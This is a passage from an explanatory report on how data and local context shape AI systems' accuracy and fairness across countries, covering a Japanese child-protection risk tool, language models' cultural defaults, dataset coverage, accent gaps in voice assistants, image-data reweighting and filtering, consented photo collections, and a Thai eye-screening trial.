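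Some experts quoted in the press said that 5,000 cases were too few to learn from. Nomura made a stronger argument, concluding that neither more cases nor a better algorithm would make the tool accurate enough. Any model must give two children with identical answers on the form the same score, however many examples it has learned from. More questions could reduce this problem, which Chen and colleagues would call noise, but the form already had 91, and staff sometimes have to decide within minutes.

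For national use, Nomura had required that the scores be reasonably accurate, that the tool fit into the work of a centre, and that no high-risk case get a low score. No statistical tool or human caseworker could be sure of meeting the last condition, but this tool would have failed even a much looser one, because 41 of 100 custody scores were judged too low.

The agency decided to postpone the tool in December 2024, a few months before the press reports. It turned to software that transcribes and summarises interviews, which could save staff time without judging risk. It also plans to develop a tool that learns from written case notes. Notes can describe how bad an injury is, but Nomura warns that each local authority uses its own format and level of detail. Kishimoto and Kudo suggest that future project teams decide in advance what results would lead them to stop.

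### What more local records would fix

Some of the faults in these tools came from unrepresentative records. The Danish model was trained on notifications from 2014 and 2015, but social workers tried it about four years later, after notifications had risen steeply. Only about 2,500 of its notifications (2.1%) were reports of physical or sexual abuse, so it had few examples of abused infants. The Japanese national tool was also built on few cases, 5,000 compared with the roughly 215,000 abuse consultations that centres handled in fiscal 2022. In a 2020 survey cited by Kishimoto and Kudo, only about a tenth of the centres that used risk assessments took steps to keep staff's ratings consistent. More records, from more recent years and with more consistent ratings, would help with these problems.

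More local records would not correct the labels. With ten times as many notifications, the first Danish model would probably still have ranked the teenager above the infant, and the Mie system would still report only how often staff had taken similar children into custody. To improve the labels, researchers would need to find out what happened to a sample of children, including those whom the authorities had left at home. The Danish developers moved toward this by using health and school records.

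Other faults come from the task itself and would remain even with perfect labels. The Danish social workers can't answer both of their questions with one number, and a form short enough to fill in during an emergency will leave out things that matter. Some outcomes may also be impossible to predict with much accuracy. Hansen and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which 160 teams used detailed data on thousands of families to predict how children's lives would turn out. The best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple model. A child's safety can also depend on things that have not happened yet, such as a violent partner moving in.

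## Language models asked about culture and values

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, programs that learn from text and produce more of it. People ask them questions whose answers depend on the country, such as what to wear to a funeral. If the user doesn't name a place, the model has to either give a general answer or default to a particular country's customs, and researchers can study these answers to find out which countries it defaults to. They can also give a model survey questions and see which country's people answer most similarly.

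### How text shapes a model in stages

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. Training reduces the average prediction error over all that text, so a language with few web pages has little influence on the result. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions.

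Fine-tuning turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example requests with chosen answers, and the model learns to imitate them. People or other programs then rate alternative answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers like the highly rated ones. These stages use far less text than pretraining, and they can also narrow the range of a model's answers. The example requests may hardly mention Nigeria, and raters may prefer answers about places they know.

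According to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026), English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, while the languages of poorer countries are scarce online even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. The table shows some languages' shares of Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web, as listed in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026). An LLM is a large language model.

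| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1,528 | 44.8% |
| Japanese | 126 | 5.2% |
| Hindi | 609 | 0.19% |
| Basque | 0.8 | 0.03% |
| Hausa | 94 | 0.003% |

English has about 90 times as much text per speaker as Hindi and about 1,000 times as much as Hausa, a major language of Nigeria and Niger. Japanese and Basque both have more text per speaker than English. Wealth therefore seems to matter more than the number of speakers, although Common Crawl still contains very little Basque for a model to train on.

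### Which country a model chooses

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues, from the University of the Basque Country and Cardiff University, wrote 1,320 questions about culture, none of which names a country. The questions cover 66 subjects, from folklore to labour markets. Examples include which traditional dances exist and what role neighbours play. The researchers drafted the questions with a language model, checked them by hand and translated them into 23 other languages. They gave all 31,680 versions to eight models and told each one to answer briefly and choose a place itself.

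Another program listed the places mentioned in each of the 253,440 answers. In a hand check of 264 answers, it was right 98% of the time, but the check covered only English, Spanish, Catalan and Basque. Its accuracy in Hausa is unknown, and it found no place in 31% of the Hausa answers.

About 66% of the answers chose a country where the language of the question is official, with shares ranging from 43% for the model Command R to 78% for GPT-4o mini. Such a choice can be appropriate, because someone who asks about everyday meals in Swahili probably wants to hear about East Africa. The problem is that the models chose unevenly among countries that share an official language. In the Portuguese answers, Brazil received 80% of the mentions of Portuguese-speaking countries, leaving 20% for Angola, Mozambique and the rest.

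When the models chose a country with a different official language, they chose Japan most often (13,261 mentions), followed by the United States (9,518) and India (3,940). The table shows mentions as a share of the answers in each language.

| Language of the question | Countries where it is official | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 31% | 27% | 19% (included in the 31%) |
| Chinese | 48% | 20% | 14% |
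| Russian | 36% | 13% | 6% |
| Korean | 59% | 10% | 12% |
| Spanish | 66% | 8% | 6% |
| Swahili | 78% | 2% | 4% |
| Hindi | 70% | 1% | 1% |

The study's title is too sweeping. More than half of the mentions of Japan came from questions in four languages: English, Chinese, Russian and Korean. In the 22 languages other than English and Japanese, Japan was ahead of the United States in 11 and behind it in 11. Five of the eight models mentioned Japan more often than the United States, two mentioned it less often, and Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned both equally. Japan was also less prominent in answers about politics and history.

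The models named more places in languages with more web text, with a rank correlation of 0.84 between a language's share of Common Crawl and the number of places named. They may have named fewer places in languages with less web text because they had less to learn from. But people also use English to write about the whole world, while most Assamese text probably concerns Assam, and a model that learned this difference would show the same correlation.

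The study has no human answers for comparison, and people might also think of Japan when asked to name a foreign custom. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) offers a partial comparison, using older models. When asked to pick a successful country and write about it, 47% of people chose one in Asia, compared with 57% to 100% of responses from each model. Eight per cent of people chose an African country, but only one model ever did. The models exaggerate a human tendency here. They don't always favour the English-speaking world. When asked which language a Spanish speaker should learn next, 56% of people suggested English, but no model ever did.

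Users also rarely tell a model to choose a place. *Location Not Found* (2026) examines questions that leave the place out. In 17.5% of responses, on average, the model gave the correct local answer but added unrequested American information. For example, a question about the user's international dialling code produced the Korean code, then those of the United States and Japan. Models defaulted to the United States most often on government, infrastructure and language. They usually avoided this on sports and other leisure topics, but it was on these topics that they most favoured the most populous country that shares the language, much like the Brazilian answers to questions in Portuguese.

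### Before and after fine-tuning

To find out when these preferences arise, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues asked eight open models the English questions, both before and after fine-tuning. The two versions of each model share their pretraining, so any difference between their answers must come from fine-tuning or from how the researchers asked the questions.

| Average per model, 1,320 questions | Base version | Fine-tuned version |
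|---|---|---|
| No usable answer | 243 | 13 |
| Mentions of Japan | 148 | 341 |
| Mentions of the United States | 299 | 343 |
| Mentions of India | 146 | 92 |
| Mentions of Russia | 26 | 3 |
| Different places named | 116 | 149 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Normalised entropy measures how evenly the mentions are spread. It is 1 if 100 mentions fall equally on four countries, and about 0.12 if 97 fall on one country and one on each of the others. Fine-tuned models therefore named more places in total but concentrated more of their answers on a few places.

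The researchers conclude that fine-tuning shifts models towards both Japan and the United States. Their figures support this for Japan, which was mentioned more often in all eight models. Mentions of the United States increased mostly because the base versions gave many unusable answers. As a share of usable answers, mentions of Japan rose from about 14% to 26%, while mentions of the United States fell from 28% to 26%. The number of American mentions fell in four of the eight models, including all three versions of Qwen, which is made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

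The Qwen models also mentioned China much more often after fine-tuning, and mentions in the smallest version rose from 32 to 310. Mentions of China fell in the Llama and Gemma models, which come from the American companies Meta and Google. This conflicts with the researchers' view that fine-tuning makes models from different countries more alike, and suggests that it can also strengthen a preference for the developer's own country.

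Another family of models, OLMo, allows a closer look because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, releases versions from between the stages. The largest changes came with supervised fine-tuning, and the later training altered the totals less:

| Model and country | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (7B), Japan | 64 | 130 | 163 |
| OLMo 2 (7B), United States | 97 | 520 | 566 |
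| OLMo 3 (7B), Japan | 35 | 395 | 478 |
| OLMo 3 (7B), United States | 186 | 212 | 171 |

Fine-tuning may simply amplify the base model's existing preferences, so that a country slightly ahead becomes the standard answer. That could explain OLMo 2, but not OLMo 3, in which the United States was far ahead of Japan before fine-tuning and far behind afterwards. The example answers used in fine-tuning probably favoured Japan. Nobody has yet checked, although the institute publishes its fine-tuning data. A researcher could count the examples that mention Japan, remove them and train the model again.

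The comparison has weaknesses. It covers only English, and the base models needed a different prompt, with sample questions and answers to show them what to do. When the researchers gave the same prompt to three fine-tuned OLMo models, the preference for Japan and the United States largely remained, so the prompt is unlikely to be the main cause.

Raw web data therefore can't be the only source of cultural narrowing, and a developer who balanced the pretraining text might still produce an assistant that keeps bringing up Japan. But pretraining still limits how well a model can answer questions about a culture. *BertaQA* (2024), a test of knowledge about the Basque Country, found that pretraining on Basque text improved a model's answers about Basque culture. The Cardiff and Basque study instead measures which country a model mentions when the prompt leaves the choice open. A model may answer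 questions about Basque festivals well but never mention them unless asked.

### Comparing models with surveys of values

The World Values Survey asks people in dozens of countries about religion, family, work and politics. Researchers can put the same questions to a model and see whose answers it matches. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari and colleagues found that the further people's culture was from that of the United States, the less an early ChatGPT model resembled them (a correlation of −0.70). Tao and colleagues (2024) compared five OpenAI models with national survey data and found them closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the later models to answer as a person from a particular country improved the match for 71% to 81% of countries.

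*Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) tested whether a model takes on local values when it answers in the local language, and found that it does not always do so. For each language, the study compared six models' answers with both local and American opinion. In Dutch, five of the six were closer to American values than to local ones, compared with three in Danish and none in Portuguese. Newer models were not consistently better. In Danish, the later models leaned less towards the United States than the early ones, but in Portuguese and English they showed no significant change.

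The language of the question still has a large effect. In *Clash of Languages*, Wang (2026) tested 11 models from five countries on 14 social and political topics in 16 languages, using about 74,000 passages. The models wrote passages for, against and neutral on each topic. A program converted each passage into a list of numbers, found the direction that best separated the passages for from those against, and measured where the passages meant to be neutral fell along it.

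The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the variation in the neutral point as the choice of model did. The models also shifted in similar ways. Each model's pattern had a correlation of 0.61 with the average of the other ten, so a user who dislikes the slant of one model in Korean will probably find much of the same slant in another. One reason for caution is that each combination of model, language and topic has its own scale. If the passages against immigration are more extreme in one language than in another, the neutral passage can appear to move even if its content stays the same.

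The developer's country may matter too. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Western models prioritise individual values such as autonomy, while Chinese models favour social ones such as harmony. This is compatible with Wang's result, since a smaller effect can still be consistent. It also fits the increase in mentions of China when Qwen was fine-tuned.

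### How far the wording decides the answer

Critics object that a model's answers to a survey may reflect how the questions are worded. *Decoding the Mind of Large Language Models* (2025) checked this by asking ChatGPT and Gemini both a question and its opposite, in four languages. The models often gave the same answer to both, and in Japanese they had a strong tendency to say yes even when this meant contradicting themselves. In these cases, the opinion a researcher attributed to the models would have depended on which version of the question they asked.

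Repeating a question does not expose a model's tendency to agree. For many questions, both models gave the same answer all ten times, and such consistency can be mistaken for a firm view.

The order of the answer options also matters. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) played spoken multiple-choice questions to models in different accents, then reversed the order of the options. For one version of Voxtral, a speech model from the French company Mistral, accuracy varied between American, British and Indian speakers by up to 1.75 percentage points with the options in one order and up to 3.5 points in the other. Reversing the options for the same speaker group changed accuracy by 1 to 5.25 points. The order could matter even more for questions about values, which, unlike these questions, have no correct answer to constrain the model's choice.

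The studies by Wang and by Fernandez de Landa and colleagues avoid this problem by asking open questions, but open questions bring other problems. *Beyond Surface Cues* (Shrestha, 2026) analysed 89,253 texts about 18 occupations, written by 12 models in English, French and Chinese. The texts seemed to reflect the culture of the language they were written in. But once they were translated, it was much harder to tell which language they came from, and harder still when the names were hidden, so a story about a nurse may look Chinese mainly because the nurse is called Li Na.

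The criticism most weakens claims that a model "holds" a country's values, particularly claims based on one wording in one format. It is less serious for comparisons that change only one factor. If a base model and its fine-tuned version had the same tendency to answer yes, that tendency could not explain a difference between them. But such tendencies can vary with the language, as the Japanese results show, so differences between languages need more checking than differences between models. Asking each question in both directions, in several wordings and with the options shuffled would remove much of the doubt.

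### Who appears in language datasets, and who makes them

Researchers also build smaller datasets to test models or fine-tune them for particular tasks, such as translation or answering questions. In *AtlasNLP*, Nwatu and colleagues catalogued 13,462 records of such datasets from papers in the field's main archive. Only 18% of the records clearly stated which country's people or texts they represented. In that 18%, five countries (the United States, China, India, the United Kingdom and Germany) accounted for 36% of the links between a dataset and a country, and 39 countries had none.

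Coverage is even thinner for particular tasks. Nwatu and colleagues sorted the datasets into 30 kinds of task and found no datasets for 79% of the possible country-task pairs. A country may have data for testing translation, for example, but none for testing whether a chatbot gives safe answers.

They also recorded where the datasets' makers worked. The table shows how many datasets about a country had at least one maker at an institution in that country.

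| Country represented | Datasets with a local maker |
|---|---|
| Denmark | 79% |
| China | 75% |
| United States | 60% |
| India | 54% |
| Nigeria | 22% |
| Egypt | 11% |

For 39 of the 62 countries with enough data to compare, most of the datasets had no local maker. This can affect the content, because the makers decide which questions to ask and which answers to accept. The figures are based on where people work, not where they come from, so a Nigerian researcher at an American university counts as an American maker.

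The count is uncertain because many datasets have no stated country. About 71% of these include English, compared with 50% of those with a clear country. As with the image captions that name no place, people may be less likely to mention a country when it seems obvious to them. If many of the unlabelled English datasets are American, the true American share is higher than the catalogue suggests. The catalogue also counts large and small datasets equally. It leaves out datasets published elsewhere, so a country with no entry may still have some data.

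A language label can't replace missing information about which country a dataset came from. Even when Nwatu and colleagues allowed indirect clues, they could not link 74% of the records to any country. Among the Portuguese-language datasets with a known country, Brazil and Portugal accounted for about 69% of the links, so a developer could add a large Portuguese-language dataset and still have almost nothing from Mozambique.

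### Accents and voice assistants

People increasingly talk to language models instead of typing, and a speaker's accent can cause a voice model to fail. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) tested two voice models, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live, on spoken questions.

| Accent | Correct answers, OpenAI | Correct answers, Google |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8% | 94.6% |
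| Indian English | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Spanish-accented | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Mandarin-accented | 88.1% | 89.8% |

Both models made nearly twice as many mistakes with Mandarin-accented speakers as with General American ones, although the gaps look small. Suppose a bank or clinic uses OpenAI's model as its voice assistant, and a caller asks it ten questions. If the model's errors are independent, the chance that all ten answers are correct is 53% for a caller with a General American accent and only 28% for a caller with a Mandarin accent.

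The test does not show what caused the gap, because neither company's training recordings were available to compare. A shortage of accented speech is a likely cause, and a second experiment in the same study gives this some support. The researchers took a speech recogniser called WavLM, whose final layer was trained on audiobook recordings from a collection called LibriSpeech, and tested it on real conversations in many accents. It got 16.1% of words wrong for the accent group it handled best and 28.7% for the group it handled worst. Some of these errors are due to the conversational style, since audiobook readers speak clearly and from a script, but that would affect every group and does not easily explain such a large difference between them. After the researchers modified the system, the two rates fell to 14.9% and 23.5%, so at least part of the gap came from the system and not from the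 accents themselves.

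## Changing the training data

If an AI system works badly for some users, its developer can change the examples it learns from. The cheapest change is to give some existing examples more weight. Developers can also stop discarding pictures they have already found on the web, or pay people to take new ones. Most of the trials described here used photographs, because collections such as Dollar Street let researchers measure results separately for rich and poor homes.

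### Making scarce examples count for more

Reweighting gives each training example a weight, and the training procedure then minimises the weighted average of the losses. The usual weight for a group is its share of the target population divided by its share of the training data. Suppose a developer has 1,000 examples, 950 from region A and 50 from region B, and that 10% of the people who will use the system live in A and 90% in B. The weights are

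A: 0.10 / 0.95 ≈ 0.105

B: 0.90 / 0.05 = 18.

The examples from A now count as 100 in total and those from B as 900, so the mix matches the target population. But nine-tenths of the result rests on only 50 examples. The effective sample size puts a number on this loss. It is roughly how many equally weighted examples would give an equally precise average:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 1,000² / (950 × 0.105² + 50 × 18²) ≈ 62.

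Adding another 950 examples from A would leave this figure at 62, while adding another 50 from B would double it to about 123. The calculation assumes that losses vary about equally in both regions and that the labels are right. The second assumption matters because one mislabelled example from B has as much influence as 171 examples from A.

Weights can't fill a coverage gap, and a gap within a group is easy to miss. If all 50 photographs from B show the outsides of houses, giving them a weight of 18 still teaches the model nothing about kitchens there. Weights also can't correct concept shift, because they don't change the labels. If Americans labelled all the pictures of crossed fingers, giving more weight to those from Vietnam reinforces the wrong labels.

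*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* describes a large trial of the same idea at Google DeepMind. Seven languages together supplied only 0.8% of the captions in a collection of 100 billion pictures. The researchers raised each language's share to 1%, which meant showing the model Hindi captions about four times as often as before, Telugu captions 28 times as often and Maori captions about 1,000 times as often. The model became better, on average, at matching pictures with captions in the seven languages, and slightly worse in the others.

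An average over seven languages can hide one that gained little, most likely Maori. About 0.001% of the captions, or roughly a million, were in Maori, and repeating them adds no new pictures or words. Before the change, the largest model picked the wrong picture for 99.5% of Maori captions, compared with 78% of Hindi captions and 56% of English ones.

### What filters remove

Developers usually filter pictures from the web before training on them. The tests on household objects showed that models can get worse at recognising things in poorer homes if developers keep only pictures with English captions or use a quality filter based on CLIP's match scores. CLIP learned from English captions, so it tends to give lower scores to captions in other languages.

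A modest difference in scores can greatly change the mix of pictures. Suppose 10% of the pictures come from a region that CLIP handles badly, and a filter keeps the highest-scoring 30% of the collection. If it keeps 32% of the other pictures but only 12% of those from the region, the region's share falls from 10% to 4%.

*No Filter* measured the effect of the language filter by training models on three versions of a Google web collection. The first had only English captions, the second had captions in all languages, and the third had the same pictures as the second, with every caption machine-translated into English. Each model was trained on 10 billion examples. The table gives the accuracy for each version, averaged over three models.

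| Test | English only | All languages | All, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household objects (Dollar Street) | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Landmarks worldwide | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Common objects in six regions (GeoDE) | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| Finding the right caption (COCO) | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |

Training on unfiltered data improved landmark recognition the most. A model trained only on English captions mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto. For household objects, the unfiltered data helped noticeably only after its captions were translated into English, perhaps because the tests used English category names. The accuracy gap between the richest and poorest homes fell from 32.5 to 27.4 percentage points, so the language filter explains some of the gap, but most of it remained without the filter.

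Developers who care about ImageNet scores have a reason to keep the filter, but the researchers found two ways to reduce the conflict between ImageNet and landmark scores. A model trained on equal parts English-only and translated worldwide data scored 48.3% on landmarks and 69.7% on ImageNet, keeping most of the gain on landmarks and losing less than a point on ImageNet. Another model trained on the worldwide data for the first half and English-only data for the second. It scored 45.3% on landmarks, slightly better than the English-only models, and 70.7% on ImageNet, no worse than they did.

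Translation can also help a quality filter select pictures by their content instead of the language of their captions. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) compares two models, each trained on the top-scoring 30% of the same web collection. For one of them, the researchers translated all the captions into English before scoring them. That model was 4.2% more accurate on GeoDE on average and 5.5% more accurate on GeoDE's African pictures. Europe had the second-largest gain, so the gains in poorer regions did not come at the expense of richer ones.

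Different quality filters can do different kinds of damage. The Google DeepMind researchers compared CLIP's filter with a classifier they had trained to spot mismatched captions. They used each filter to select 5 billion pairs, with a random sample of 5 billion English pairs as the baseline. The table shows error rates, so lower is better.

| Test | Random sample | CLIP filter | Google's classifier |
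|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 23.9% | 26.5% |
| Naming household objects (Dollar Street) | 49.4% | 51.4% | 47.1% |
| Naming landmarks | 44.2% | 46.4% | 70.2% |
| Telling which region a picture is from (GeoDE) | 55.8% | 63.7% | 71.3% |

(The larger Dollar Street errors given earlier for the CLIP filter average the naming test with a test of guessing where a picture was taken.)

Filtering with Google's classifier made the model better at naming household objects but far worse at naming landmarks. Errors on household objects fell by 0.4 points for the poorest group of homes, 1.6 for the richest and 3 to 4 for the two groups in between. A developer who checked only the average for household objects would have approved this filter.

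A filter can also learn directly from tests. In *Filter Like You Test*, Shechter and Carmon (2025) trained a program to estimate how useful each picture is for a chosen set of tasks, and they report the result mainly as accuracy on ImageNet. The choice of tasks therefore determines which pictures the filter keeps. If the tasks included naming objects in poor homes, the same method might keep more pictures of such objects. Discarding low-scoring pairs is still central to training these models, according to *What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026).

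Collecting far more unfiltered data has brought limited gains. The Google DeepMind researchers increased their collection from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs while keeping the amount of training the same. The largest model's error in guessing where Dollar Street pictures came from fell from 59.1% to 53.7%, but its error in naming the objects fell only from 48.6% to 47.4%. The researchers' conclusion that the larger collection reduces disparities holds for the regions in GeoDE, but the income gap on Dollar Street barely changed, falling by 0.9 points in two of the three model sizes and rising by 0.6 in the other.

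### Paying people for new photographs

*GeoDE* (Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues, 2023) was an attempt to build an image dataset without taking pictures from the web. The company Appen paid more than 4,500 people around the world to take new, well-lit photographs of everyday objects, with the object filling at least a quarter of the frame. The 61,940 images cost $1.08 each, or about $67,000 in total, not counting the researchers' time.

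People tend to post pictures of things they find interesting, so they rarely post pictures of dustbins. Because GeoDE's contributors photographed whatever they were asked for, its stoves look more used than those in ImageNet and include more single burners. But most of its pictures come from 19 countries, of which only Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa are in Africa. It also leaves out wild animals that live only in some regions and puts temples, mosques and churches in one category. A model trained on GeoDE can therefore learn that stoves look different in different places, but not what a particular region's wedding clothes look like.

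To test whether GeoDE pictures improve a model, Ramaswamy and colleagues started with 38,353 ImageNet pictures and replaced 29,820 of them with GeoDE pictures. Because the total stayed the same, any gain came from the kind of picture, not the number. They retrained only the last layer of an existing model, and its accuracy on other GeoDE pictures rose from 66.9% to 87.8%.

Much of this gain probably came from learning the style of GeoDE's photographs. Accuracy on European pictures rose by 20.1 points, although ImageNet already had plenty of pictures from Europe. Accuracy on African pictures rose by 24.0 points, and the gap between the two regions narrowed from 7.2 to 3.3 points. This narrowing reflects the value of regional variety better than the overall gain does.

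A test on Dollar Street, a set of photos that other photographers took in other homes, gives stronger evidence. Recognition improved for 10 of the 13 kinds of object, and for light fixtures it rose from 36% to 63%. The researchers report that the average rose from 60% to 69%, but a simple average of their 13 figures shows a smaller rise, from 67% to 74%.

They also compared how useful each collection's pictures are for training, picture for picture. A model trained on 250 Dollar Street pictures was as accurate on Dollar Street as one trained on 3,000 GeoDE pictures. On GeoDE's test, even a model trained on 4,788 Dollar Street pictures was less accurate than one trained on 250 GeoDE pictures. Ramaswamy and colleagues take this as a sign that GeoDE's pictures are more useful. It also suggests that a few pictures from the target collection can be as useful as many more from elsewhere.

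Fine-tuning on Dollar Street produced an even larger gain. In *The Dollar Street Dataset*, Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues first tested seven kinds of existing model, counting an answer as correct if any of a model's top five guesses was right. Average accuracy was 18.0% in the poorest quarter and 57.4% in the richest. They then fine-tuned one of the models on 60% of the pictures, with no home appearing in both training and testing. Its accuracy averaged 75.0%. MLCommons, which hosts the dataset, reports accuracy of 70% or better at every income level.

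Part of the improvement comes from how the models were tested. The original models had to choose among ImageNet's 1,000 categories, but during fine-tuning a model can learn that only the categories matching 96 Dollar Street topics occur. It can also learn Dollar Street's convention of labelling things by their use, such as "toothbrush" for a picture of a hand, which raises its score without making it more useful. The even results across incomes are still encouraging, but confirming them would require testing the fine-tuned model on pictures of poor homes from another source.

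Photographs of people cost much more, because the people in them have to consent. Sony AI released one such collection, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), in November 2025. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025, *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*). The people in the images supplied most of the labels, such as ancestry and pronouns. The *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) gives its purpose as evaluating fairness, so developers would use it to find faults in a model, not to train one.

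Xiang and colleagues paid suppliers about $308,500 for 28,703 images, an average of $10.75 each. They kept only about a third of these, so each image in the final collection cost about $30. Quality checks, legal work and a data platform added roughly $450,000, raising the cost to about $74 per image, not counting the salaries of the project's 25 staff. Problems with consent or copyright forms alone ruled out 5,855 images.

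Even at this price, FHIBE is less varied than pictures from the web. People usually stand close to the camera and near the centre of the frame, which probably helps explain why many models did better on FHIBE than on scraped test sets. A developer who relied on it alone could underestimate how often a system fails in ordinary use. About 45% of the images come from Africa, but only 0.3% come from low-income countries. Contributors had to be adults and pass a short English quiz, which excludes many people whom other collections also miss.

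A collection the size of the widely used version of ImageNet (1.2 million images) would cost about $1.3 million at GeoDE's price per image. One the size of LAION-400M would cost about $430 million, or $4.3 billion at the price Sony paid per image received. For now, paid photographs are more practical for testing and fine-tuning than for the first stage of training.

### When added data lowers accuracy

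In the GeoDE trial, accuracy on Dollar Street fell for three kinds of object: dustbins (from 76% to 68%), stoves (89% to 85%) and medicine (80% to 78%). The new pictures replaced ImageNet pictures, so the model may have lost useful examples. The two datasets may also have defined objects differently. GeoDE's contributors were told that a stove meant an electric, gas or induction cooking surface, while Dollar Street labelled objects by their use, so its stoves could include a wood fire.

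The models trained on worldwide data scored lower on ImageNet for a similar reason. Every model was trained on the same number of examples, so each picture with a Hindi caption replaced one with an English caption. More training might make up some of the difference, although the trial did not test this.

The order of training also matters. *No Filter* gives results for two models trained on five parts English-only data to one part translated worldwide data. The model trained on both kinds throughout scored 70.3% on ImageNet, while the model trained on the worldwide data at the end scored 68.5%. Since the proportions were identical, the difference came from the order. Their scores on landmarks were almost the same, at 46.4% and 46.2%. A developer who fine-tunes a model for a new country should therefore check that it still works in the old one.

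Adding data from one place can make a model less accurate in another when the two places need different answers. Suppose a model learns from 40 American pictures of crossed fingers, all labelled harmless, and is right about every such picture in America. A developer then adds 60 pictures from Vietnam, all labelled offensive. If the model has no information about where a picture comes from, its best single answer is "offensive", which is right for 60 of the 100 training pictures and wrong for every American one. More training won't solve this. The developer has to include the country as an additional input or train a separate model for each country.

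A model can also learn to recognise where a picture came from instead of what it shows. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that a simple classifier could tell GeoDE pictures from Dollar Street pictures 96.1% of the time, partly because the collections contain different objects. If a developer took dustbins from GeoDE and everything else from the web, a model might come to treat GeoDE's style of photograph as evidence of a dustbin. The startup with the blood test had the same problem when all its healthy volunteers were students. Ramaswamy and colleagues reduced this risk by swapping pictures within each category, which kept the balance between categories the same.

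### Consent, pay and control

Collectors who take pictures from the web seldom ask the people in them for permission. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that collectors usually pay the workers who label the pictures, but rarely the photographers or the people shown. Even a photographer who chose a free licence years ago may not have expected anyone to train AI on the picture. Xiang and colleagues add that developers often wrongly assume such a licence also covers the privacy of the person photographed.

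Dollar Street's families signed consent forms, but the project didn't pay them. Photographers could spend up to a day in a home and offer a small gift, such as a family portrait or a toy. The organisers wanted participation to be voluntary and did not want photographers to pay for access to homes, which is a reasonable concern when a family lives on less than $50 a month. But the licence allows commercial use, so a company can profit from a picture of a family's kitchen without paying the family.

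Xiang and colleagues object that the collectors of Dollar Street did not present AI development as its purpose. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that people may not have had this use in mind. They let anyone ask for pictures of their home to be removed, and they left out pictures whose consent forms did not meet newer privacy rules.

FHIBE's contributors agreed specifically to AI use, and the median payment was 12 times the local minimum wage for the time involved. But suppliers offered more for people who were hard to find, such as older people, which gave others a reason to submit photographs of strangers who had not consented. The researchers removed 3,848 suspicious images. A later check suggested that about 3.5% of the people in the remaining collection might not be the ones who had submitted the pictures, and the researchers removed those they had found.

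Contributors to FHIBE can withdraw at any time and keep their payment, and Sony has promised to replace the pictures where it can. This gives them more control than most datasets do, but withdrawing can't remove what a model has already learned. Copies can also outlast a withdrawal. Xiang and colleagues note that some retracted datasets still circulate in altered forms. People whose pictures are in a private collection have even less control. Google does not release its 100 billion pairs, so a family in Nepal has no practical way to find out whether a picture of its home is among them.

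Some people object to having their data collected on any terms. The workshop "Please Don't Include Us" expressed this view, and Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that collecting more data from marginalised groups can add to their "hypervisibility", the excessive attention they already receive. For a group that the police watch closely, a system that recognises its members more reliably may be worse than one that often fails. But the police can still use the system to search for people who stay out of the training data, and their absence may make a false match more likely.

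Developers can sometimes fix a fault without collecting data from more people. Xiang and colleagues found that three face-matching models were less accurate for people who use the pronouns "she/her", and traced much of the difference to greater variety in their hairstyles. They suggest making the models less sensitive to hair instead of gathering more photographs of these people. Developers would still need some consenting people to test the changed models on.

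Individual consent cannot fully resolve an objection that a whole group shares. If 1,000 volunteers from a community let a company train a facial recognition system on their faces, the system may also become better at recognising other members of the community, including those who refused to take part.

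## Checks and legal duties before use in a new place

People with diabetes can develop diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness if nobody catches it early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only about 200 retinal specialists, half of them in Bangkok. Nurses in local clinics therefore photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, which can take up to ten weeks. Google had used more than 130,000 images from an American collection and from Indian hospitals to build a program that could grade the photographs in minutes. A trial of the program began in Thai clinics in late 2018.

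### Eye screening in Thailand

In the first Thai test, reported in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) ran the program on 29,943 archived photographs from all 13 of the country's health regions. It found 96.8% of the photographs that showed at least moderate disease, compared with 73.4% for the doctors, nurses and technicians who graded them locally. These figures leave out 4,595 photographs, about 15% of the total, that the program, the local grader or both had judged unreadable. The researchers acknowledge that excluding them may have made the program look better than it was.

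When an AI system can't read a photograph taken in a clinic, a patient is left waiting for a result. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics. Google's system rejected more than a fifth of the images taken there, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Google had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject images below a certain standard, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

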